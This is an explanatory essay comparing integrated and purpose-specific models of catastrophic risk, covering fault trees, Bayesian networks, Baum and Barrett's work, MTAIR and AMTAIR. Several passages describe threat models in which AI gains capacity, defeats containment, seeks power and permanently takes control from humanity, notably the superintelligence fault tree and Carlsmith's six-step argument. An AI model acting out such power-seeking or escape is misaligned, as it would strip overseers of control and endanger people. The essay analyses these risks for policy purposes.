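# One integrated model or many purpose-specific models for catastrophic risk policy

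## What a catastrophic risk model is, and the choice between one and many

A catastrophic risk model is a structured account of how a hazard could lead to very large harm, usually with probabilities and sizes of harm. The hazard may be an engineered pathogen, a reactor fault, an asteroid, or an AI system that helps an attacker. Governments use these models to write rules and divide budgets, companies use them to decide whether a product is safe to release, and insurers use them to set prices. Whoever commissions the work must decide early whether to build one comprehensive model of the risk factors or several narrower ones, each for a particular question. Analysts disagree about which is better, and the choice affects how people can safely use the results.

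*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation assigns them a likelihood and a severity. Each scenario follows one chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. A well-formed scenario names the event that starts the chain, the conditions that must already hold, the later events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them, and the resulting harm. Neither part is much use alone, because a scenario does not help anyone compare dangers until it has a probability, and a probability is hard to check or act on without the scenario behind it.

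*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets", where each triplet gives something that can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) dates the first full-scope use of the methods to the US government's Reactor Safety Study of October 1975.

### The basic equation

For a single scenario, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply three quantities:

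$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency of the initiating event} \times \text{probability that the sequence completes} \times \text{size of the harm}$$

The initiating event is whatever starts the chain, such as a pipe break in a reactor or an attacker's first attempt. Suppose (the figures are invented) that criminal groups make 20 attempts a year to black out a city through the control system of its power grid. An attacker gets into the network with probability 0.5. Attackers who get in reach the control software with probability 0.2, and those who reach it cause a blackout with probability 0.1. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 20 attempts a year cause 0.2 blackouts a year, or one every five years on average. If a blackout costs $500 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year.

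If the attackers have an AI system that raises the last probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected loss doubles. The extra $100 million a year is the uplift, meaning the increase in risk, or in an attacker's success, due to access to an AI system.

A model with many scenarios repeats the calculation for each and adds up the results, provided the scenarios do not overlap. But very different risks can have the same expected loss. An event that costs $100 billion and happens once in a thousand years has the same expected loss as the blackout, $100 million a year, yet few governments would treat the two alike. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, considers the expected loss insufficient for a decision maker who cares more about the extremes than the average. Such a person needs the whole distribution, which gives the probability that losses will exceed each level.

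### How analysts build a model and fill it in

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each later success or failure, with a probability on every branch. For example, after a pipe breaks in a reactor, the emergency cooling either starts or does not. If it does not, the operators either restore it in time or fail to, and so on until every path ends in safe recovery or in damage to the core. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The blackout example needed only one product because its event tree has only one path to harm.

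A fault tree runs the other way, starting from an undesired outcome and working back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. It links the causes through AND gates (all must occur) and OR gates (any one is enough). Nuclear analysts use the two kinds of tree together. As the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, the event tree shows which safety systems a plant needs after a given fault, and a separate fault tree analyses how each system could fail. Analysts can also draw a fault tree for something that has never happened. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) describe one for a takeover by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. For a catastrophe to occur, the AI must both gain the capacity to take over and use it harmfully. Each of these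 conditions depends on others, such as a failure of containment. Baum and Barrett think much of the tree's value lies in laying out the assumptions, since any numbers on it will often be very uncertain.

Trees become awkward when one factor affects several steps. A Bayesian network handles this better. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows without loops, in which each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Suppose an attack has two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, both succeed 25 percent of the time. But if half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1, both steps succeed 41 percent of the time, even though each still succeeds half the time overall. Skill is a common cause, meaning a factor that raises or lowers several probabilities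 at once, so multiplying them as if they were independent gives the wrong answer. A Bayesian network includes skill as a variable with an arrow to each step. The drawback is that the number of probabilities needed grows quickly. A yes-or-no variable needs 8 if three other such variables point to it, and 1,024 if ten do.

Nobody knows most of these probabilities exactly. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by running the model many times, each time drawing a value for every parameter (any number the model needs) from its range of uncertainty. If the middle probability in the blackout example lies anywhere between 0.05 and 0.4, ten thousand runs will give ten thousand expected losses between $25 million and $200 million a year, and the analyst can report the spread instead of a single figure. Touzet and colleagues warn of "garbage in, garbage out", since the simulation adds no knowledge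 to what the analyst puts in.

Where records are thin, the ranges come from expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts and combining them. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, experts first estimate alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and the analysts combine the revised figures. For each number, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. This format is meant to curb overconfidence. The process is slow, as one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field under attack, and few people know both.

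### Why catastrophes are hard to model

Insurers can use records of past car accidents to price car insurance, but catastrophes have few past cases or none. The ones that worry policymakers most are, in the words of Baum and Barrett, "large, complex, and unprecedented". The absence of past cases is only weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. If a type of event has not happened in fifty years, its constant annual probability could still be anything from negligible to an alarming 6 percent or so and be compatible with the record at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

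The lack of cases weakens every method. A tree may be missing a branch for something nobody has yet seen. The probabilities in a Bayesian network and the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation rest on the judgement of experts who have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Analysts also cannot check the finished model in the usual way, as they would by comparing a flood model with flood records. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the AI catastrophes modellers want to anticipate have not occurred, and that near misses are poorly documented.

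The standard remedy is to break the unprecedented event into parts that do have precedents. Engineers analysing the first nuclear power plants had no history of accidents at such plants, but Paté-Cornell describes how the US Navy's experience with submarine reactors filled part of the gap. The remedy works as far as the parts resemble something known, and it tends to work worst at the end of the chain of events, where the harm occurs. This is true even of asteroids, perhaps the best understood of the global risks. Baum and Barrett report that Reinhardt and colleagues (2016) could calculate that an asteroid as small as 300 metres across might strike with the energy of 200 megatons, where earlier work had put the minimum at a kilometre. But it is still unclear what such an impact would do to human civilisation. Similarly, for reactors, the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*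 gives relatively small uncertainties for the frequency of core damage and the largest ones for deaths, illness and economic loss.

### Scope and granularity

Scope and granularity are two design choices that are easy to confuse. Scope is how much of the whole range of risks a model covers, and granularity is how finely it divides each pathway from hazard to harm. Jackson and colleagues discuss them separately, which matters because more of one does not make up for a lack of the other.

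The UK government's National Risk Register is broad and coarse. It covers threats from pandemics to cyber attacks, and places each on a single grid by bands of likelihood and impact. The cyber models of Murray and colleagues are narrow and fine-grained. Each covers one kind of attacker, one kind of target and one method of attack, often with tens of parameters. A single annual probability for an asteroid strike would be narrow and coarse. A model that is both broad and fine-grained is possible in principle, but the work required grows quickly. In cyber offence alone, Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method before they cut the list to the most important.

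A model whose scope is too small underestimates the total risk, because the scenarios it omits add nothing to the total. An old remedy is to add a final scenario for all "other" possibilities. TU Delft's university course text *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* describes this as common practice. It keeps the gap visible, but someone still has to assign it a probability. Poorly chosen granularity can push an estimate either way. Broad steps can hide the mechanism that matters, while fine steps require numbers that nobody has. A critic who calls a risk model too simple may be referring to its scope or its granularity, and the two problems need different fixes.

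An integrated model is a single risk model meant to include all the important risk factors and the connections between them, and to answer many questions. The most ambitious proposal of this kind comes from Baum and Barrett, founders of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. They want to cover nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, AI and the other global risks in one study. A purpose-specific model is designed to answer one question for one kind of user, and its builders choose its contents and form to suit. For example, a regulator could use one to determine whether a particular AI system increases the damage from ransomware attacks beyond an agreed limit.

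An integrated model has wide scope by definition, but it may be very coarse, with as little as one probability for each hazard. The word "integrated" can mislead because it has a second use. When Touzet and colleagues call for an integrated modelling process, they mean that analysts should tie their numbers closely to their scenarios. Analysts could do that with one model or many.

### What policymakers ask of a risk model

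Officials, executives and insurers use these models to answer four main questions. The broadest is how large the total risk is. The answer is a sum over scenarios, so its accuracy depends on which scenarios the model includes.

A regulator more often wants to know whether the risk has passed a threshold meant to trigger a decision such as a pause or an audit. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a figure that Murray and colleagues present as an example for AI. The absolute value of the risk matters here because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can put a system on the wrong side of the threshold.

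A less accurate model can often answer the third question, which protective measure reduces the risk most. In the blackout example, a measure that halves the attackers' chance of reaching the control software reduces the risk more than one that cuts their chance of causing the blackout by a quarter. That holds whether they make 20 attempts a year or 200, because the number of attempts multiplies both results equally. Errors in shared factors don't change the ranking, so a model that gives a poor estimate of the total risk can still give a good ranking of measures that act on the same scenario.

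The last question is where to spend money. Baum and Barrett divide an action's reduction in the probability of global catastrophe by its cost. Suppose one programme costs $10 million and lowers the annual probability by 1 in 10,000, while another costs $1 million and lowers it by 1 in 50,000. The second reduces the probability twice as much per dollar. Choosing the best set of actions within a fixed budget is what mathematicians call a knapsack problem, and several small programmes can be a better choice than one large one. Baum and Barrett acknowledge that the ratio simplifies by treating all global catastrophes as equally severe.

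### Three positions

Supporters of an integrated model think catastrophic risks and the measures against them are so connected that only a model of the whole can guide policy. Supporters of purpose-specific models think each of the questions above should have its own model. A third group wants a compromise, either modules or an ensemble. Modules are parts of a larger model that have fixed inputs and outputs and that analysts can replace or use alone. An ensemble is a set of models of the same quantity, run side by side and compared or averaged. Nuclear analysts already use something like modules. The NRC feeds the estimated frequency of core damage into a model of radioactive release, then feeds the release into a model of the harm to people and land.

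The positions differ on three points. The first is how much detail the evidence can support when so many of the numbers come from judgement. The second is what separate models leave out, especially shared causes. The third is whether a single model can serve a regulator, a company and an insurer, who need different things from it.

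## The case for one integrated model

Supporters of an integrated model point out that a government has one budget for all its precautions, and that many precautions affect more than one hazard. A model of a single hazard can rank measures against that hazard, but it cannot show whether the money would prevent more harm elsewhere, or whether a measure makes some other catastrophe more likely. Two projects have tried to build something larger. Baum and Barrett tried to bring all the global catastrophic risks into one study, and a group of AI researchers tried to put the whole debate about catastrophic risk from AI into one diagram.

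### All the global risks in one study

Baum (2015) presented the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's new flagship project as a search for the best ways to prevent a permanent global catastrophe. The project would combine the risks much as integrated assessment models in climate policy combine the economy and the climate. Baum and Barrett's plan, set out two years later, has four core questions: what the risks are, how big they are, what actions can reduce them, and by how much. The last two matter most to them, because money may be better spent on a smaller risk if measures against the largest one are expensive or hardly reduce it.

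Their full formula for comparing actions, adapted from Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017), multiplies the fall in probability per dollar by X, the severity of a global catastrophe:

$$\text{expected cost-effectiveness} = \frac{P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{with}}}{C} \times X$$

C is the action's cost, and X is the size of the harm. Baum and Barrett count the loss of every future generation as part of that harm, so X could be astronomically large, and they cannot rule out that it is infinite. A government can still rank its options without knowing X, because X is the same factor for every action and cancels out when they are compared.

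With a single X, a measure against a disaster from which survivors would rebuild can score as well as a measure against human extinction. And if X is infinite, calculations that divide one infinite quantity by another have no definite answer. Baum and Barrett leave both problems for a fuller analysis.

Their comparison with a knapsack problem also needs care, because each item in the textbook problem has a fixed value, whereas the value of a precaution often depends on which others are taken. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening this century, and two measures each halve that chance. Either one alone removes 0.5 percentage points. Together they remove 0.75, because the second halves only the risk that remains after the first. A planner who scored them separately and added the scores would expect to eliminate the risk. Baum and Barrett allow for such connections by rewriting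 their four questions to cover systems of risk and suites of actions instead of one risk and one action.

### Measures that reduce several risks

Some precautions help against many hazards. Baum and Barrett's main example is resilience, society's ability to keep working through a disaster or recover from one. Spare capacity in supply chains would help after a pandemic, a war or a volcanic eruption. It would be useless only against disasters that kill everyone at the outset, which Baum and Barrett consider a small share of the global risks. An analyst who models only one hazard counts only part of the benefit of such a measure.

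Barrett shows how much this can matter by comparing two measures: tracking asteroids and deflecting the dangerous ones, which would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years, and stockpiling a year's food for all 7 billion people then alive, which would cost $1.8 trillion. Barrett assumes that tracking removes 10 to 90 percent of the risk from asteroids that telescopes can easily see, and does nothing about other risks. The stockpile is assumed to remove 10 to 90 percent of the risk from those asteroids, from dark comets that telescopes may miss, and from nuclear war, since any of these could ruin harvests. The table gives the average fall in the annual probability of a global catastrophe for every $1 billion spent, in chances per 100 million.

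| Risks in the model | Asteroid tracking and deflection | Food stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 4 | 0.2 |
| Asteroids, comets and nuclear war | 4 | 10 |

Tracking is 20 times as cost-effective as stockpiling when the model leaves out nuclear war, but stockpiling is 2.5 times as cost-effective as tracking when the model includes it. This reversal is fairly robust to the uncertainty that Barrett included. Tracking has a 99.9 percent chance of being the better measure without nuclear war in the model, and stockpiling has an 80 percent chance with it.

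Barrett describes the model as simple and notional, and the reversal depends heavily on the assumed annual probability of a catastrophic nuclear war, which ranges from zero to 1 in 1,000 and averages about 3.7 in 10,000. With Barrett's other assumptions unchanged, the stockpile would lose its lead if the average were below about 1.3 in 10,000, which is well within that range. So the wider scope changes the recommendation, but makes it depend on a probability that nobody knows well. Barrett also leaves budgets out of the calculation. An agency with $10 billion could pay for the asteroid programme but not the stockpile.

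### Measures that reduce one risk and raise another

Suppose a measure cuts risk A from 1.0 percent to 0.6 percent but raises risk B from 0.5 percent to 0.7 percent. Its net benefit is about 0.2 percentage points, but a model of A alone would show a benefit of 0.4. That difference could easily change a decision. A rival measure at the same cost that cut A only to 0.7 percent and left B unchanged would be better overall, with a benefit of 0.3 points, but it would rank second in the model of A.

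Trade-offs like this are common among the global risks. GCRI's *Cross-Risk Evaluation & Prioritization* gives the example of nuclear power, which can reduce global warming but increase the risk of nuclear war. In 2019 Baum published a study of another trade-off, the use of nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids. One catastrophe can also set off a second. In a 2013 paper, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra consider what happens if society collapses while using geoengineering to hold down the temperature, and the cooling stops.

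The largest trade-off in Baum and Barrett's paper concerns artificial superintelligence. Such an AI might cause a catastrophe, but a safe one might prevent many others. Whether to switch it on therefore depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. If an AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and would otherwise remove every other global risk, switching it on would lower the total risk only if the other risks added up to more than 10 percent. The decision requires estimates of those other risks, which even a good model of AI risk alone would not provide.

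An integrated model is most useful for assessing trade-offs between risks, but inaccurate estimates also do the most damage there. If the measure in the first example raised risk B by 0.5 points instead of 0.2, it would do more harm than good. Baum and Barrett acknowledge this sensitivity and point out that measures that reduce both risks depend less on accurate estimates, because it matters less which risk is larger.

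### How far Baum and Barrett got

Baum and Barrett describe their paper as a concept with some initial work. It contains no estimate of the total risk and no ranked list of actions. The most developed component was the fault tree for a takeover by superintelligent AI, from Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). The tree divides the two main conditions for a catastrophe into six narrower ones. Barrett and Baum call it version 1.0 and offer it as a foundation for later quantitative work.

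Later components listed by GCRI include two models from 2018, one of the probability of nuclear war and one of its impacts. Like most of the institute's detailed modelling, they treat one risk at a time. In practice, the integrated assessment has been more a framework for choosing and relating separate models than a single model that anyone can run.

Barrett gives several reasons why the full version is hard to build. The risks interact in more ways than anyone could model, and analysts would not know how much they had left out. Modellers also have to decide how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. And no single well-funded body exists to act on the results. Many organisations make the decisions, from NASA to Walmart, whose supply chain choices affect how well society could withstand a disaster.

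Barrett's proposed remedy is for analysts to first cover all the risks and measures coarsely, using ranges wide enough to include any plausible value. They would then add detail wherever better information could change a decision. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that an integrated model is too big to build, because the first version could be small. But that version's wide ranges might not separate the good measures from the bad.

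Baum and Barrett also considered how the results would reach people with power. The most direct route is to show decision makers the analysis. This sometimes works. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said that research on nuclear winter influenced him. But it often fails, because many people do not share the ethics behind the analysis, or they have political or economic reasons to reject it. A less direct route is to connect the risk to an issue that people already care about. For example, the 2014 Ukraine crisis gave researchers an opening to talk about nuclear war. The least direct route is to encourage actions that reduce the risk by pointing to their other benefits, which need not involve mentioning catastrophe. For example, people who cycle to work for their health also reduce carbon emissions.

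The less direct routes make little public use of a model's numbers, but an analyst might still need them in private to decide which actions are worth promoting. Baum and Barrett also want officials to give analysts information. If officials explain that they cannot take a certain action, the analysts drop it from the knapsack problem. If officials could take it but are reluctant, the analysts add the cost of persuading them.

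### Mapping the debate about AI

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) grew out of a disagreement among AI researchers about whether advanced AI posed a catastrophic risk at all, whereas Baum and Barrett wanted to compare a set of risks. The arguments about AI had become long and tangled. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped the main disagreements and the connections between them, and the MTAIR team, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, set out to extend the map. In 2021 the team published a preliminary version in a series of posts, Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and explained that they wanted to turn the map into software that could accept probabilities as inputs.

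The model consists of modules that open to show smaller diagrams. Some hold inputs, such as progress in computer hardware and neuroscience, and analogies with human evolution. These feed into modules on how people might build AI that roughly matches human abilities, how suddenly it might then improve, and whether training might produce a system with a goal of its own. Other modules cover research meant to make AI safe, and the last ones cover bad outcomes, including a takeover by AI with harmful goals and a slower loss of human control.

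Much of an integrated model's value comes from the links between its parts. Whether advanced AI would act like an agent with goals affects whether it would try to improve itself or design successors, which affects how fast its abilities might grow and therefore how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who disputes the first step can follow the consequences through the diagram. Where several modules use the same variable, the software displays linked copies of it, so modelers cannot assume fast hardware progress in one part of the model and slow progress in another.

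An arrow from one variable to another in the model means that information about the first should change the estimate of the second, but only some arrows represent causes. For example, the history of human evolution may help researchers estimate how quickly machine intelligence could improve, even though evolution does not cause progress in AI. Non-causal arrows are good enough for forecasting but not for predicting what a policy would do, because changing an indicator of danger does not change the danger itself. Anyone who wants to use the model to compare safety measures therefore has to check which arrows are causal.

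The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program in which users draw variables as boxes and arrows and attach formulas and probability distributions to them. They planned to ask experts for probabilities and run Monte Carlo simulations to estimate quantities such as the probability that AI of roughly human ability arrives by a given date, or that a given safety approach prevents a catastrophe. Users would be able to replace any expert's figure with their own.

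In 2021 most of this quantitative work was still only planned. Before asking for any outside estimates, the team found that experts used the same words for different things. Asking when human-level AI will arrive is of little use if respondents define it differently or reject the concept. The team therefore began with an exercise from anthropology, in which experts sort cards bearing technical terms into groups and explain their choices, but it had tried this only among its own members. It was also unclear who counted as an expert, since the people who best understand a proposed danger are often those who already worry about it.

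The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an initial software version that "can incorporate probability estimates". The team had mapped the debate in detail but had not yet used that map to estimate the risk.

### Carlsmith's argument as a working model

By 2023 the project had a model that produced numbers, though it covered one argument and not the whole map. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the MTAIR modellers use a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asks whether AI that seeks power could permanently destroy humanity's potential. Carlsmith splits the question into six propositions and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

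1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan, understand their strategic situation and match or outdo people at important tasks.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in harmful ways than to build ones that do but still look useful.
4. Harmful systems go into use and cause damage on a very large scale.
5. The damage grows until people lose control for good.
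6. That loss of control destroys humanity's potential.

Carlsmith multiplied the six probabilities and got about 5 percent by 2070. The Analytica version has roughly 150 objects, and anyone can open it in a web browser and enter their own figures. It also includes answers from specialists whom Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, asked to review the report. Their answers imply a median probability of catastrophe of 9.15 percent, but they vary widely. In a distribution the modellers fitted to the answers, about one expert in ten would put the probability above 17 percent. The model treats the six answers as independent, although the modellers doubt that they are.

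Some reviewers left gaps because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith split up the question. Any shared model has this problem, because it lets people enter their own numbers but not their own structure. Participants in a later workshop similarly objected that the focus on power-seeking AI left out catastrophes that could arise from rapid social or technical change without any system seeking power.

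A model's structure can matter more than any of its numbers. Suppose one analyst lists six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and gives each a probability of 60 percent. Multiplying them gives a risk of about 5 percent. If another analyst lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and also gives each 60 percent, the chance of survival is about 5 percent and the risk is about 95 percent. Carlsmith's model has the first structure, while some of the more pessimistic researchers argue in the second way. The modellers are unsure which is right and would like to include both.

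They had not done so. Their model contains only one detailed account of how AI might cause a catastrophe, supplemented by simple general considerations such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. They explain that different arguments often rest on incompatible concepts, and that by some counts the field has five partly overlapping worldviews. In the long term, they plan to treat several detailed models as competing experts and give each a weight. This is sensible, but it is close to an ensemble.

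### Building models automatically

The expert time required was another obstacle. Valentin Meyer's 2025 master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, estimates in its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that formalising one argument by hand, the way MTAIR did, takes 200 to 400 hours of expert work. To remove this obstacle, the thesis proposes AMTAIR, a system in which language models read arguments about AI risk and turn them into Bayesian networks.

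AMTAIR works in two stages. In the first, a language model reads a text and picks out the variables and the influences between them. For example, if a passage argues that advanced AI will improve itself, then seek power, and so endanger humanity, the model would produce a chain of variables linked by arrows. A person can correct this structure before any numbers are added. In the second stage, the program generates a question for each probability the network needs, and the language model answers it. The model uses the author's figures where there are any, and otherwise converts words such as "likely" into numbers or makes its own estimate. Ordinary software then assembles the network and checks it for loops.

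The second stage is the weak one. Carlsmith's argument alone led to more than 100 probability questions, but the original gives only six probabilities. Where the text provides no answer, the network uses the language model's guess, which a reader could easily mistake for the author's opinion. Meyer fills the remaining gaps with a rule that assumes as little as possible, and describes the results as conservative. But the rule assigns 50 percent to a yes-or-no variable, which is hardly conservative if the event is a rare disaster.

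Meyer tested AMTAIR on a textbook example about rain and a lawn sprinkler, and then on Carlsmith's report. In *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the design, Meyer considers the second test a success because the network kept the main steps of the argument. But the part of the network printed there is inconsistent. It gives existential catastrophe a probability of 5 percent. It also gives humanity a 20.8 percent chance of losing power to AI, and a 95 percent chance of catastrophe if that happens, which together imply a probability of almost 20 percent.

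To see how well people do the same job, Meyer asked Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer to work separately on a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about the dangers of present-day AI. They largely agreed on which factors influence which, but their probabilities for the same link differed by up to 30 percentage points. Each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. The comparison suggests that readers can recover an argument's structure from a text fairly easily, but not its probabilities, though the sample was small, with only two readers and one paper.

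Nobody has measured AMTAIR's accuracy. In the appendix *Bucknall Case Study*, Meyer predicts how the system would do on the same paper but does not score it. The thesis mentions a structural accuracy of 70 to 80 percent only as a level at which the system might be useful. In the *Discussion* chapter, Meyer concedes that AMTAIR may extract two separate claims where a human reader would see one connected argument, and describes adversarial tests that still need to be run.

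Even an accurate version of AMTAIR would only partly answer the objection of cost. Writing an argument as a network would take less work, but the probabilities would be no better, because even a better language model cannot find a number that the text does not contain. Experts would still have to supply it. AMTAIR also produces a separate network for each text rather than an integrated model, and those networks use different terms and divide the subject differently. In *From Prototype to Platform*, another appendix, Meyer writes that comparing and combining them would require common vocabularies, standards for exchanging models and benchmarks for accuracy. Easier extraction therefore helps supporters of separate models at least as much as supporters of an integrated one, and leaves the hard work of joining models largely undone.

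### Why supporters still want a single model

Neither project produced a finished integrated model, so the case for one rests mainly on argument. The simplest argument is that a single model would require everyone to use the same definition of catastrophe, time period and background assumptions. Researchers disagree widely about what counts as a global catastrophe. Baum and Barrett cite one definition that requires the death of at least a quarter of humanity, and another whose threshold lies between ten thousand and ten million deaths. If an asteroid team used the first and a pandemic team the second, their probabilities would not be comparable, and a donor who relied on them might fund the wrong programme.

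The same consistency lets officials compare spending on different risks, which matters because, as GCRI points out, a dollar can only go to one of them. However, separate teams could agree on definitions and time periods without sharing a model. An official could then put their results side by side and apply Baum and Barrett's formula. The need for comparison is therefore a stronger argument for common standards than for a single model.

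The argument from interactions is harder to answer with standards alone. When different teams model risks A and B, nobody may be responsible for estimating how a measure against A affects B. In a single diagram, analysts can more easily notice and question a missing arrow from that measure to B, which makes them more likely to look for trade-offs. But the modellers still have to think of the interaction and estimate its size, and Barrett expects many interactions to remain outside any model.

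Supporters also hope that a shared model will help opponents disagree productively, as MTAIR did in one case. A pseudonymous writer, Froolow, had calculated that properly accounting for the uncertainty in Carlsmith's six probabilities lowers the estimated risk. The MTAIR modellers reproduced the effect and found that it came from using the median. As they increased the uncertainty, the median estimate fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, but the average barely moved.

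To see why in a smaller case, suppose a disaster requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Their product can be 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81. The median is 0.09, but the average is 0.25, the same as if each step had a probability of 0.5. Since decisions based on expected harm depend on the average, the modellers concluded that the fall in risk was an illusion. Settling this would have been much harder if each side had used a different model.

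Still, people can sometimes locate a disagreement without numbers. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments about AI into their premises and compares them. Two AI researchers it covers, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and mostly agree about present facts. Comparing their premises did not resolve their dispute, but it showed that they disagree about whether developers can ensure lasting safety by improving their safeguards step by step. LeCun thinks developers can, while Yampolskiy compares the task to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more.

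The best evidence that a shared model can bring opponents together comes from outside catastrophic risk. For decades, environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies could not agree on what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. According to the MTAIR project, a project called Rigs-to-Reefs changed this with a model that focused the discussion on specific assumptions, aims and options. Eventually 20 of the 22 organisations supported the same plan, and California wrote it into law. But the Rigs-to-Reefs model was purpose-specific by the definitions used here, because it dealt with a single decision that the organisations had already identified.

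## The case for separate models built for particular questions

Supporters of purpose-specific models want most risk modelling to work as Rigs-to-Reefs did, with a separate model for each decision. Their case draws partly on an old debate in biology about what any model can do, and partly on recent work on AI risk. In that work, two groups have proposed ways to model AI-enabled cyber attacks, one to estimate the damage and the other to judge whether the danger has passed a limit.

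### The debate over what a model can do

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins argued that no model can maximise generality, realism and precision at once. A general model applies to many systems, a realistic one includes the causes that operate in them, and a precise one gives exact predictions. To improve two of these qualities, modellers have to give up some of the third.

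Levins found biologists making each of the three sacrifices. Some gave up generality, studying a few species closely to make exact short-term forecasts. Physicists who had moved into biology tended to give up realism. Their equations for predators and prey were exact and applied widely, but left out much of what affects real animals. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only the direction of an effect, such as whether a population would rise or fall.

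The reasons for the trade-off were mostly practical. A model that included everything would have too many parameters to measure, equations too hard to solve, and solutions nobody could interpret. Computers can now solve far harder equations, but they have not made the parameters easier to measure.

Risk modellers face the same choices. Baum and Barrett's plan to cover all the global risks puts generality first. Modellers give up generality when they model one kind of cyber attack in detail, and precision when they roughly rank safety measures. If Levins was right, merging the three approaches would not produce a model with all their strengths.

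The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993) that nothing in logic forces this trade-off. A standard example from population growth illustrates their point. In the simplest model, a population of size N grows at a constant rate r:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN$$

A second model adds crowding, with K as the largest population the habitat can support:

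$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Adding a variable for crowding makes the second model more realistic. It also makes the model more general, because the model covers crowded populations as well as uncrowded ones, for which K is very large. Once r and K have values, the second model's predictions are just as exact as the first's.

Supporters of an integrated model can use the same argument, since a large enough risk model could contain every narrow model as a special case. But someone has to estimate K, and if the data on crowding are poor, the larger model may predict worse than the smaller one, even though it describes population growth better. The trade-off therefore matters for people with limited time and evidence, but it sets no fixed limit on the size of a model.

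In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, not by how faithfully it represents its subject overall. Adequacy also depends on who uses the model, with what methods and in what circumstances. If an official must choose between two options next week, a detailed model that takes six months to run is inadequate, however accurate it is, but a crude model that ranks the options correctly may be adequate.

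Parker's view makes an integrated model harder to defend. A model's success on one question is not evidence that it will succeed on another, so a model meant to answer many questions needs a separate check for each, and such checks are hard to make for catastrophes. The view does not automatically favour separate models, because one model might be adequate for several purposes, and a narrow model might fail at its only one.

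### What 22 experts concluded about AI risk

Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument about AI in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They drew on literature reviews, their own analysis, and a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. They aimed to list and clarify open questions, mainly about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about some ways of losing control of AI.

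Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that the field should expect to need several models instead of a single unified one. They regard this variety as a strength, both because ensembles are valuable and because different questions call for different models. Judging whether an AI system has passed a risk threshold requires a model that is clear around that threshold, while choosing between safety measures requires one that accurately represents how each measure reduces risk. Jackson and colleagues warn that using one model for both raises the risk of "systematic distortions".

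The paper gives no worked example, but one can be built from another of its points. It suggests that enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while a rough indication of direction may be enough to rank safety measures. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers can cause harm by two routes. Route A is well understood and causes $100 million of damage a year. Route B is poorly understood. The best estimate of its annual damage is $40 million, but the true figure could be as high as $200 million. A cautious regulator checking a threshold would use $200 million for B.

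| Measure | Yearly saving, using best estimates | Yearly saving, using the cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the damage from route A | $50 million | $50 million |
| Halve the damage from route B | $20 million | $100 million |

If the two measures cost the same, an official who used the regulator's model to choose between them would probably pick the wrong one. The cautious figure for B is sensible for the threshold, but it overstates the benefit of acting on B.

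A single model that included the whole range for route B would avoid this mistake, because officials could use the upper end to check the threshold and the average to rank the measures. The need for caution is therefore a weak argument for separate models.

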